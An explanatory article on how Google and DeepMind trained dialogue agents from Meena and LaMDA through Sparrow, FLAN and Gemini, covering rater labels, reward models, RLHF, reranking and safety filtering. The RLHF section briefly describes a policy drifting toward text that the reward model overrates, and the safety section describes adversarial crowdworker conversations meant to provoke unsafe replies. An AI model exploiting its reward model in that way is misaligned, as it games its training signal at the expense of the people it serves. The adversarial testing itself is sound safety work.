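# Google and DeepMind dialogue agents from LaMDA and Sparrow to Gemini

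## What Google's dialogue agents are and how they are trained

A dialogue agent is a language model trained to hold a conversation with a user. Google's current agent is Gemini, which descends from Meena, a chatbot that Google researchers presented in January 2020. All of these systems start out as programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. That training enables them to write fluent English, but it gives them no particular tendency to answer a question, to answer truthfully, or to decline a dangerous request. Developers add those tendencies through further training, which makes up most of the work of building an agent.

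Two laboratories with the same parent company did the early work. Google Research built Meena, LaMDA, FLAN and PaLM. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built Gopher, Chinchilla, GopherCite and Sparrow. The teams worked separately and from different base models, but DeepMind's researchers drew on Google's published work. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) notes that the rules they wrote for Sparrow resemble LaMDA's safety objectives. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a large team within Google Research, to form Google DeepMind, which developed Gemini.

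### Pre-training

The question "How old is Rafael Nadal?" can illustrate the whole process. It comes from *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meena's successor, and the right answer at the time was 35.

A language model cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. LaMDA's vocabulary holds 32,000 of them. A neural network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next; the program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Pre-training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that real text becomes probable. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training minimises

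$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

a sum that grows large whenever the network gave a low probability to the token that in fact followed. Thoppilan and colleagues did this with 1.56 trillion words of web documents and public dialogues. Their largest network had 137 billion parameters and occupied 1,024 of Google's TPU chips for almost 58 days.

In a corpus like that, the text after the question about Nadal may be an age, another question if the page is a quiz, or a joke if it is a forum. Any age given depends on when someone wrote the page. In the LaMDA paper's example, the model's draft reply is "He is 31 years old right now", which was four years out of date. A larger network can memorise more facts, but making the network larger does nothing about facts that change after training. It also did little for safety. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this because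 the corpus contains both safe and unsafe text, and pre-training only fits the model to that mixture.

The simplest way to make a pre-trained model act as a chatbot is to give it a prompt. DeepMind's researchers put a hand-written sample conversation between a "User" and a well-behaved "Agent" before the user's question, so that the most probable continuation was a reply in the Agent's manner. This turned Chinchilla, a pre-trained model with 70 billion parameters, into a usable chatbot without changing any of those parameters, and the prompted model was the starting point for Sparrow. Training that comes after pre-training and shapes how the model behaves is called post-training.

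### Learning from examples and from choices

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the desired response. The loss usually counts only the response's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions. An example for the Nadal question could pair it with "He is 35 years old." For Google's LaMDA examples, crowdworkers looked up doubtful claims and rewrote the replies. The model learned from these examples to send out a search query and then correct its own draft. If the examples cover many tasks, each phrased as an instruction, the procedure is called instruction tuning, which Google Research developed in FLAN.

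SFT requires somebody to write or select every response, and a model that only imitates good replies gets no direct information about bad ones. Preference data addresses both problems because it records which of several responses a rater judged better, and picking a good reply is usually easier than composing one. When DeepMind collected such data on factual replies for Sparrow, raters saw an unfinished dialogue and four possible continuations, two of which the model had produced after a web search. Suppose that for the Nadal question, the two replies produced after a search are "He is 35 years old" and "He is a Spanish tennis player", each with a snippet from a web page, and the other two are "He is 31 years old right now" and "I love watching him play!" A rater who reads the snippets will pick the reply with the correct age.

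A reward model turns many such choices into a score for any reply. In Sparrow's case it was a further copy of Chinchilla, fine-tuned to output a number $r$ for a response in its conversation. Training adjusts the numbers until they predict what raters choose:

$$P(\text{rater picks } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

If the four replies above score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the reward model predicts that the rater will pick them with probabilities of 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. When the rater picks the top one, training raises its score slightly and lowers the others. Glaese and colleagues also added a random reply from elsewhere in the data to each comparison, so that the model would learn to give off-topic answers lower scores.

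The finished reward model can score millions of replies that no person has read, but its scores are estimates of the raters' approval. A rater who does not follow tennis and sees no snippet could easily prefer a confident "31", and the reward model would then learn to give that answer a higher score. Glaese and colleagues say that human supervision works only if the raters are well informed and motivated, which was one reason for showing them the web evidence next to the reply.

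### Using the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The model being trained, called the policy, receives the question about Nadal and writes a whole reply, which the reward model scores. The training algorithm then makes the tokens of that reply more probable if the score was better than expected, and less probable if it was worse. This lets the policy learn from its own mistakes without anyone supplying the right answer.

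The scores are only estimates, so a policy that chases them without restraint can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, or give much the same high-scoring reply to everything. DeepMind's team guarded against that collapse with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the model it started from. In its usual form the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(c,s)\,] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(s \mid c)}{\pi_0(s \mid c)}\right],$$

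where $c$ is the conversation so far, $s$ a reply that the policy $\pi$ writes, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose there are only two possible replies, "35" with a reward of 1 and "31" with a reward of 0, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 30 and 70 percent. Changing these to 90 and 10 percent raises the expected reward by 0.6 and produces a divergence of about 0.79. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.08, much smaller than the gain. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is larger than the gain, and the best compromise gives the correct reply a probability of only about 54 percent. A heavy penalty therefore protects the model's fluency and variety but also preserves its errors.

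Reranking, or best-of-N, uses the reward model's scores without changing the dialogue model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system samples N replies, scores them and shows the one with the highest score. Sparrow used eight replies, four written directly and four written after a search. If a model gives Nadal's correct age 30 percent of the time, eight independent samples will include it at least once in about 94 percent of cases, and the user will see it if the reward model gives a correct reply the highest score. Reranking requires extra computation for every question, while RLHF requires a lot of computation during training but adds none to each reply. Developers can use both together.

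### Ranking at Google, reinforcement learning at DeepMind

Google trained LaMDA with supervised fine-tuning and ranked its candidate replies, without using reinforcement learning. Its raters labelled each reply on its own, for instance as sensible or not, and LaMDA learned to predict those labels, which were then used to choose among its candidate replies. DeepMind's raters compared replies, and DeepMind also used the resulting reward models for reinforcement learning in GopherCite and Sparrow. Google's ratings therefore mostly determined which candidate the user saw and which past dialogues LaMDA was trained to imitate, while DeepMind's directly changed what the model was likely to write.

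DeepMind's method, RLHF, required more models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward models and a model that estimates the expected score. Glaese and colleagues made this practical by training only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, so that five models could share the lower 64.

In DeepMind's tests of Sparrow, combining reinforcement learning with reranking gave the best trade-off between pleasing raters and following the rules. The tests compared it with prompted and supervised versions of Chinchilla, but not with LaMDA, which had a different base model and different raters. The results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning adds something to prompting and supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show which laboratory had the better agent. The merged laboratory trained Gemini 1.0 with supervised fine-tuning, then reward modelling,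 then RLHF.

### The systems from 2020 to 2026

| First published or announced | System | Built by | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Meena | Google Research | Open-ended chat, scored by people for sense and specificity |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google Research | Fine-tuning for quality, safety and groundedness |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google Research | Instruction tuning |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | A 280-billion-parameter base model, prompted to converse |
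| March 2022 | GopherCite | DeepMind | Answers with quoted evidence, trained by RLHF |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | A smaller base model trained on far more text |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google Research | A 540-billion-parameter base model |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | Written rules, each judged separately |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Google Research | Instruction tuning on more than 1,800 tasks |
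| February 2023 | Bard | Google | A chatbot for the general public |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind | One model family for text, images, audio and video |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | Inputs of up to a million tokens |
| February 2024 | Gemma | Google DeepMind | Smaller models with downloadable weights |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 | Google DeepMind | An experimental version that reasons before answering |
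| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Google DeepMind | Reasoning as a standard part of the main models |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | A new generation of multimodal reasoning models |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | Coding, office work and cyber defence |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | Long projects and stronger cybersecurity skills |

The later rows reflect a change in the purpose of training. In *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini Team (2025) describes its leading model as a "thinking model", meaning that it generates reasoning text before answering. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presents the whole Gemini 3 series as reasoning models. By the fourth generation, Google was advertising its models more for work than for conversation. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a co-author of the Sparrow paper, announced Argon on 30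 September 2026 as a model for coding, "enterprise knowledge work" and cyber defence. Google opened it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 13 October.

Carbon followed on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest model. It became generally available on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Google then released two cheaper models, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes Hydrogen as fast and suited to everyday tasks, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presents Neon as a model for complex coding and analysis. Hydrogen is also available worldwide in Google Search (EconoTimes, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*, 2026).

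Google publishes model cards, short documents on how it designed and evaluated a model, for most of its models. On 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's public list of these documents, *Model cards*, included Argon but not Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon. Google also published a longer account of Argon, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Model training is one of several headings in the report, along with safeguards that operate while the model is answering and the monitoring of accounts after launch.

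## Scoring replies and choosing the best one in Meena and LaMDA

Developers must define a good reply before they can pick the best of several, but in ordinary conversation a remark such as "I love tennis" has thousands of acceptable responses. Translation researchers often score a program by counting the words its output shares with a human version. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that such scores agree poorly with people's opinions of dialogue. Their paper introduced Meena, a network with 2.6 billion parameters that Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To evaluate Meena, they looked for questions that crowdworkers could answer quickly and with reasonable consistency.

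### Meena's two questions

After pilot studies, the Meena team settled on two criteria for human ratings, sensibleness and specificity. A rater first decides whether a reply makes sense, and marks it as not sensible if anything seems confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply passes, the rater decides whether it is specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible response to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

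To show why the second question is necessary, the team built GenericBot, a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But they found none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39 percent of DialoGPT's. DialoGPT scored higher on SSA, with 51 percent to GenericBot's 35 percent.

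These judgements are noisy. Raters agreed with one another on 76 percent of sensibleness labels and 66 percent of specificity labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was only 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. The team therefore had five people label each reply and drew conclusions only from averages over many replies. When the team repeated the evaluation of Meena's best pre-trained version seven times with fresh samples, SSA varied by only one or two percentage points.

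Google tested chatbots in two ways. In the static test, every system responded to the same 1,477 short conversations, which Google called the Mini-Turing Benchmark. In the interactive test, people chatted with a bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. The full version of Meena scored 79 percent in the interactive test. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56 percent each, DialoGPT scored 48 and Microsoft's XiaoIce scored 31.

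People talking to each other scored 86 percent. Their replies were sensible 97 percent of the time but specific only 75 percent of the time, since people also run out of things to say. The comparison with Meena is approximate because the human conversations came from company volunteers who knew their partner was a person, whereas people sometimes say strange things to a chatbot to test it.

XiaoIce's score shows how narrow SSA is. XiaoIce scored lower than GenericBot, although the two figures come from different kinds of test. XiaoIce's designers optimised it for long-term engagement, and volunteers reported that its replies displayed empathy and personality, which SSA does not measure. Adiwardana and colleagues list empathy, humour and deep reasoning among the qualities a fuller measure might include.

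### Perplexity as a substitute for raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the team also looked for a number that a computer could calculate. It used perplexity, which is the pre-training loss per token converted back from a logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a real reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The perplexity is about 6.3, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 6.3 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. The best Meena network reached 10.2, with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens.

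*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes a comparison of eight versions of Meena that differed in size, architecture and training. Versions with lower perplexity had higher SSA. The relationship had an $R^2$ of 0.93, meaning that a straight line accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the human scores. The result was surprising at the time and suggested that Google could approach human-level conversation simply by predicting text better.

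The evidence for that hope was thin. All eight points came from one family of models trained on the same data, and Adiwardana and colleagues noted that the line might not continue at lower perplexities. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a system turns its probabilities into a reply. Meena's best pre-trained version scored 72 percent, and the team raised this to 79 percent without changing the network's perplexity. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), Facebook's paper on its rival chatbot BlenderBot, reported a larger effect. When the researchers forced one of their models to write at least 20 tokens per reply, judges preferred its conversations to those of the same model without the constraint by 83 percent to 17.

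### Choosing by probability

Meena chose its replies by a method called sample-and-rank. The network generated 20 candidates independently, and the program showed the one to which the network gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. A temperature setting controlled how readily the network picked less likely tokens. A high temperature produces more unusual words, such as names, but also more mistakes.

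Generating 20 candidates instead of one raised SSA by about 10 points, but generating 400 lowered sensibleness. This is probably because the most probable text is often poor conversation, and choosing from a larger pool produces replies closer to it. When the team asked Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" and used a search algorithm to find highly probable replies, the results included "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Ordinary sampling gave answers about snorkelling, beaches and growing up in a desert.

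Two further changes took Meena from 72 to 79 percent. Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens, at a slightly higher temperature, added two points. About a third of the interactive conversations had ended with Meena repeating itself, so a hand-written rule discarded any candidate that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. This added the other five points. A separate classifier removed potentially toxic candidates, but Google still withheld a public demonstration, and Adiwardana and Luong gave safety and bias as the reason.

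### Interestingness and the five-person vote

Like Meena, LaMDA sampled several candidate replies, but it chose among them using predictions of how raters would judge them rather than the network's own probability. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and Google also trained versions with 2 and 8 billion. Half of the training data was dialogue from public forums. The rest was web pages, Wikipedia and documents about programming, which made LaMDA a general language model as well as a chatbot.

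As models improved, sensibleness and specificity no longer distinguished good replies from adequate ones. In an example from Thoppilan and colleagues, a user asks how to throw a ball. The reply "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" is sensible and specific but useless, while a better reply describes how to hold the ball and swing the arm. They therefore added a third label, interestingness, for replies that would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that are unexpected, witty or insightful. The mean of the three percentages is called SSI.

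To collect training data, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, in that order, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" each time. A reply earned a label if at least three of them said "yes". Raters who did not find a reply sensible skipped the other two questions, and those who found it sensible but not specific skipped the last one. Skipped questions counted as "no".

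The paper gives the size of this dataset as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The larger figure means an average of 19 turns per conversation, which fits the required length, while the smaller means fewer than 10, which is below the minimum. The smaller figure is about half the larger, so it may count only LaMDA's side of the conversations, though the paper does not explain the difference.

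### Collecting safety labels

A witty, specific reply can still be harmful, so the team wrote a separate list of things that LaMDA should never say. The list develops Google's published AI principles and has three parts:

- **Harm.** This covers instructions for violence or self-harm, as well as medical and financial advice, explicit sexual content, gratuitous profanity and the promotion of alcohol or gambling.
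- **Unjust treatment of groups.** Examples are slurs, dehumanising comparisons and claims that one group is inferior to another.
- **Misinformation and divisive opinion.** LaMDA was to avoid conspiracy theories and claims that contradict expert consensus. It was also to avoid taking sides for or against a political party.

Participants in the United States then held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, amounting to 48,000 turns, in three modes. In the natural mode they talked about whatever they wanted, in the sensitive mode they chose a topic they considered controversial or uncomfortable, and in the adversarial mode they tried on every turn to provoke an unsafe reply. The natural mode shows how the model behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it, and the adversarial mode produces the unsafe replies a classifier needs to learn from. Even so, about 86 percent of the labelled replies were safe.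 Harm was the most common problem, with 5,570 replies, followed by bias with 2,560 and misinformation with 1,260.

Three crowdworkers judged each reply against the objectives. A reply received a safety score of 1 if at least two of the three answered "no, this does not violate the objective" for every objective, and 0 otherwise. The wording suggests that the team counted the votes separately for each objective. If so, a reply could pass even when all three crowdworkers found it unsafe, as long as each thought it violated a different objective.

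A vote of three is also unstable for borderline replies. If 40 percent of all raters would object to a reply, three raters chosen at random will still pass it about 65 percent of the time. Google later measured the problem. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had more than 100 people from varied backgrounds rate each of 350 adversarial conversations with LaMDA. Google's safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. The experts alone considered 30 percent unsafe, and the crowd's majority alone considered 4 percent unsafe.

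These percentages do not apply to the whole collection, because Aroyo and colleagues chose a balanced sample of safe and unsafe conversations. A larger panel makes the majority more stable, but here the majority was still more lenient than the experts, who also write Google's guidelines for raters. This matters for LaMDA because a classifier trained on crowd labels would learn the more lenient standard.

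### One network as writer and judge

To teach LaMDA to predict these labels, the team wrote each rated reply as a line ending in the name of a quality and a rating, for example "What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1". Other lines ended in "INTERESTING 0" or "UNSAFE 0". The loss counted only the final rating, so the network learned to judge the reply rather than write it. The team also trained the same network to generate replies, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

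Using the same network to write and score replies saves computation. By the time LaMDA has written a candidate, it has already processed the conversation and the reply. To score the candidate, the system appends the word "SENSIBLE" and takes the probability that the next token is 1. It then does the same for the other qualities. Each score requires processing a few extra tokens, whereas a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again.

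When a user writes something, the system goes through four steps:

1. The generator writes several candidate replies.
2. The network predicts the safety and quality ratings of each candidate.
3. The system discards every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold.
4. It ranks the remaining candidates and shows the one with the highest value of

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

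The team gave sensibleness three times the weight of the other qualities because this worked well for all of its measures.

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do?" The table shows three invented candidates with invented scores, and the safety threshold is 0.8.

| Candidate | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
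| A. "Slip a sleeping pill into its dinner. Worked on my uncle's beagle!" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 4.25 |
| B. "That sounds annoying." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.20 |
| C. "Record a night of it and play it to your neighbour. Owners often sleep right through." | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 3.99 |

Candidate A has the highest quality score, but the system removes it before ranking because drugging a dog could harm the animal. B is slightly more likely than C to make sense, but C is much more specific and interesting, so the user sees C. C would still win if its probability of being sensible fell to 0.62. Below that, B would win because sensibleness has triple weight in the score.

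This scheme adds up the scores for the three qualities but treats safety as a threshold. If safety were a fourth term in the sum, a dangerous reply could still be chosen if it were entertaining enough. The threshold excludes candidate A however witty it is.

The team also used the classifiers to select training data. It ran them over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data and kept the 800,000 classified as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. It then fine-tuned the generator on these so that more of its candidates would be good. This let the team use a modest number of human labels to select a far larger training set, without anyone writing new replies. For the largest model, all of LaMDA's fine-tuning, including a later stage that trained it to look up facts, took 36 hours on 64 chips, about one six-hundredth of the chip time used for pre-training.

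### Results at three sizes

For quality, raters judged replies to the Mini-Turing Benchmark. For safety, the team used 1,458 turns held out from the adversarial data. The figures are percentages of replies, and "tuned" refers to the finished LaMDA, including the stage for looking up facts.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 |
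| Pre-trained, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 |
| Pre-trained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
| Tuned, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 |
| Tuned, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 |
| Tuned, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 |

Making the pre-trained model almost 70 times larger improved all three qualities a little and cut unsafe replies from 15.2 to 12 percent. Tuning the largest model cut them to 4.8 percent. The smallest tuned model beat the largest pre-trained one on every measure in the table. With only the quality and safety tuning, the largest model scored 92.8, 77.1, 23.2 and 94.6, so the stage for looking up facts added little to these four scores.

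Sensibleness improved with both size and tuning, rising by more than 10 points between the smallest and largest tuned models. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a model with only pre-training might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to match LaMDA's 92.3 percent. They also write that scaling combined with tuning significantly improves safety, but in their figures nearly all of the gain comes from tuning. The tuned models' safety scores differ by less than two points, and each score, based on 1,458 test turns, has a margin of error of about one point.

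The paper does not separate the effect of filtering and ranking from that of training on the 800,000 selected turns, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from LaMDA generating better replies and how much from discarding bad ones.

The paper's examples show what the safety score rewards. Asked how to get rid of homeless people, the pre-trained model replied, "Send them off to war!" LaMDA, the tuned model, replied that some people will always have bad luck or mental illness, and suggested offering help. The replies to a user who wrote of feeling depressed were less reassuring. The pre-trained model suggested a walk, then a friend, then a psychiatrist, while LaMDA suggested a stand-up comedy show, after which "you will forget about it". The safety objectives list what a reply must not contain, so a reply can satisfy all of them without giving a person in difficulty what they need.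 Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tuned replies they selected are still problematic.

### How good was the human baseline?

On several measures, LaMDA came close to the crowdworkers who wrote replies for comparison. It beat them on interestingness but remained well behind them on safety. The paper warns that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, since they had little training and no incentive to write excellent replies. The interestingness result is therefore weak evidence of how LaMDA would compare with a good conversationalist.

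In a more practical test, the team had LaMDA and the pre-trained model each play two roles, one impersonating Mount Everest to teach facts about the mountain and the other recommending music. Raters found 65 percent of LaMDA's Everest replies helpful, compared with 18 percent of the pre-trained model's. For music, the figures were 57 and 31 percent. Replies had to be correct to count as helpful, so some of this advantage came from LaMDA's ability to look things up. Still, LaMDA improved on more than the qualities that raters had scored for its training.

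### Labels compared with preferences

Yes-or-no labels don show which of two sensible, specific and interesting replies is better, even when any reader would prefer one of them. LaMDA's classifiers break such ties by giving each reply a probability, but this measures how likely raters are to say "yes", not how much better one reply is. The safety labels are equally coarse. A mild swear word and instructions for an assault both receive a 0, which Thoppilan and colleagues list as a limitation.

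Comparisons are better at detecting small differences, and they avoid the problem that some raters are more generous than others. Roller and colleagues used them to challenge Meena's results. They complained that Google had released neither the model nor the exact wording of its questions, and that the people chatting with Meena knew which bot they were talking to, since some greeted it by name. When judges read Meena's published conversations next to BlenderBot's, 75 percent preferred BlenderBot for a long conversation. *LEGOEval* (2021) reports a repeat of the test with a smaller version of BlenderBot, which won by 72 percent to 28.

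Comparisons can also mislead. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) notes that judges using the same method preferred BlenderBot to real human conversations 49 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the 2020 chatbot conversed as well as people, since Roller and colleagues themselves reported that it repeated phrases and lacked knowledge when questioned in depth. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares several rating methods and concludes that each fails in some cases.

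The choice of method also affects which reply people judge to be better. In an experiment described in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored replies from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two sets of scores disagreed about the better reply in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see two replies together. A developer who switches from labels to preferences may therefore train the model towards a different idea of a good reply.

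For safety, labels have an advantage over preferences because they judge each reply on its own, which a threshold like LaMDA's requires. A reward model trained on raters' choices between replies learns only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions of what raters choose. Its scores can therefore identify the best of four replies, but they cannot show whether any of the four is fit to send. DeepMind's Sparrow used both kinds of data, with preferences for general quality and separate labels for violations of its rules.

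### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

A filter can only choose among the replies the model generates. Suppose an adversarial user finds a prompt for which 90 percent of candidate replies are unsafe. If the system samples 16 candidates independently, there is an 18.5 percent chance that all of them are unsafe, which would leave even a perfect filter with no safe reply to choose. Reinforcement learning can make the model less likely to generate unsafe replies in the first place, whereas LaMDA's selected dialogues only provided good examples for it to imitate.

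The filter also inherits the classifier's errors, and sampling more candidates gives it more chances to let a bad reply through. Rare failures are the most worrying because the classifier had few examples of them. Thoppilan and colleagues found that most participants in the adversarial conversations discovered common problems but not unusual ones. Reinforcement learning would not have solved this, because a reward model trained on the same conversations would have the same gaps.

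However, filtering is easier to adjust than the results of reinforcement learning. The threshold is a setting outside the network, and the paper suggests that developers could choose a different one for each application, depending on its risks. A homework helper for children could discard more candidates than a tool for novelists, with no further training. After reinforcement learning, the balance between safety and liveliness is part of the network's parameters, so changing it usually means training the model again. Separate scores also make faults easier to trace, and the team used replies with low safety scores to develop specific remedies.

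## Teaching a model to follow instructions with FLAN and Flan-PaLM

Google trained LaMDA to converse, but people also ask dialogue agents to translate sentences, summarise emails and answer questions about documents. A pre-trained model often continues the text of such a request instead of carrying it out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instructed LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter network, before any dialogue tuning, to translate "The dog runs" into French. It wrote "The dog runs after the cat".

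The usual remedy was to phrase the task as text to complete. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) gives an example in which the user types "The movie review 'best RomCom since Pretty Woman' is" and the model fills in "positive" or "negative". This is a zero-shot prompt, which contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts several before the question. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI presented in 2020, was much better at reading comprehension with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot ones. Both kinds take skill to write, and Google's researchers wanted a model that would respond to a plain request. They used a method called instruction tuning and named the resulting model FLAN, for "Finetuned Language Net".

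### Turning datasets into instructions

Writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have been expensive, so the team reused 62 existing public datasets. It grouped them into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). For each dataset, the team wrote ten templates with blanks to fill with the dataset's items.

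One item comes from CommitmentBank, an inference dataset. In the passage, a woman talks about riding her exercise bike and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The claim to check is "she really enjoys it", and the correct label is "No". Two of the FLAN wordings turn this item into the following training examples:

| Template | What the model reads | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The passage, followed by: Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "she really enjoys it"? | No |
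| 2 | Premise: the passage. Hypothesis: she really enjoys it. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | No |

A list of the permitted answers follows the question, in this case "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say". Without the list, the model might divide its probability among "no", "not really" and "she doesn't", and "yes" could then be more probable than any one of them. Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a negative film review instead of labelling a review as positive or negative.

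The training program mixed all the datasets and picked a random template for each example. Some translation datasets have more than ten million examples, while CommitmentBank has 250, so sampling in proportion to size would have shown the model 40,000 translations for every CommitmentBank example. The team therefore counted each dataset as having at most 3,000 examples when setting the proportions, which reduced the ratio to 12 to 1. The tuning was ordinary supervised fine-tuning and took less than 2 percent as many steps as pre-training.

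### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

The team held out whole clusters of tasks because a model trained on one set of trivia questions may do better on another set without having learned anything about instructions in general. To test FLAN on inference, it trained a version without any inference tasks. It also left out the paraphrase datasets, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also imply each other. Each held-out cluster required its own model, so the FLAN results come from several models.

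FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks. The paper's abstract still gives 19, the count before the team rescored one trivia dataset on the questions OpenAI had used. On the first round of ANLI, a difficult inference test with three possible answers, FLAN averaged 47.7 percent across its templates. GPT-3 scored 34.6 percent, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

GPT-3 had different pre-training data, so the comparison with LaMDA's untuned network better measures the effect of tuning. Bosma and Wei report an improvement on all but four of the 25 tasks. Tuning helped least where the task was already to continue a text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a short description, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4 percent, far below GPT-3's 78.9. On ReCoRD, a test of filling gaps in news stories, it fell from 87.8 to 67.8 percent.

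Wei and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the instructions or just from training on many tasks. They trained one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the task and dataset names before each input. When given plain instructions for unseen tasks, the version trained on bare inputs averaged 37.3 over four task clusters, the version trained with names averaged 46.6, and the version trained with full instructions averaged 55.2.

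Using ten differently worded templates per dataset instead of one had almost no effect, which the team had not expected. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results on unseen clusters by almost 10 percent. FLAN remained sensitive to phrasing. On CommitmentBank it averaged 64.1 percent across templates but scored 83.9 percent with the template that had done best in development, though the test has only 56 questions. It also failed some very easy instructions, such as returning the second word of a sentence. When a user asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

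### Why tuning hurt the small models

Instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Bosma and Wei suggest that a small network may not have enough parameters to perform many tasks. On this view, a small model uses all its capacity to learn the training tasks, while a larger model has some left for following new instructions.

Later results make that explanation doubtful. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of T5, an older family of Google models, on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. Only the smallest model's score on unseen exam questions peaked before the full number of tasks. The others were still improving, including T5-Base, which has far fewer than 8 billion parameters. The harm in 2021 may have had as much to do with the base model or the narrower data as with size. The T5 results cannot show which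 factor was responsible, because T5 has a different architecture.

### Flan-PaLM and the Flan Collection

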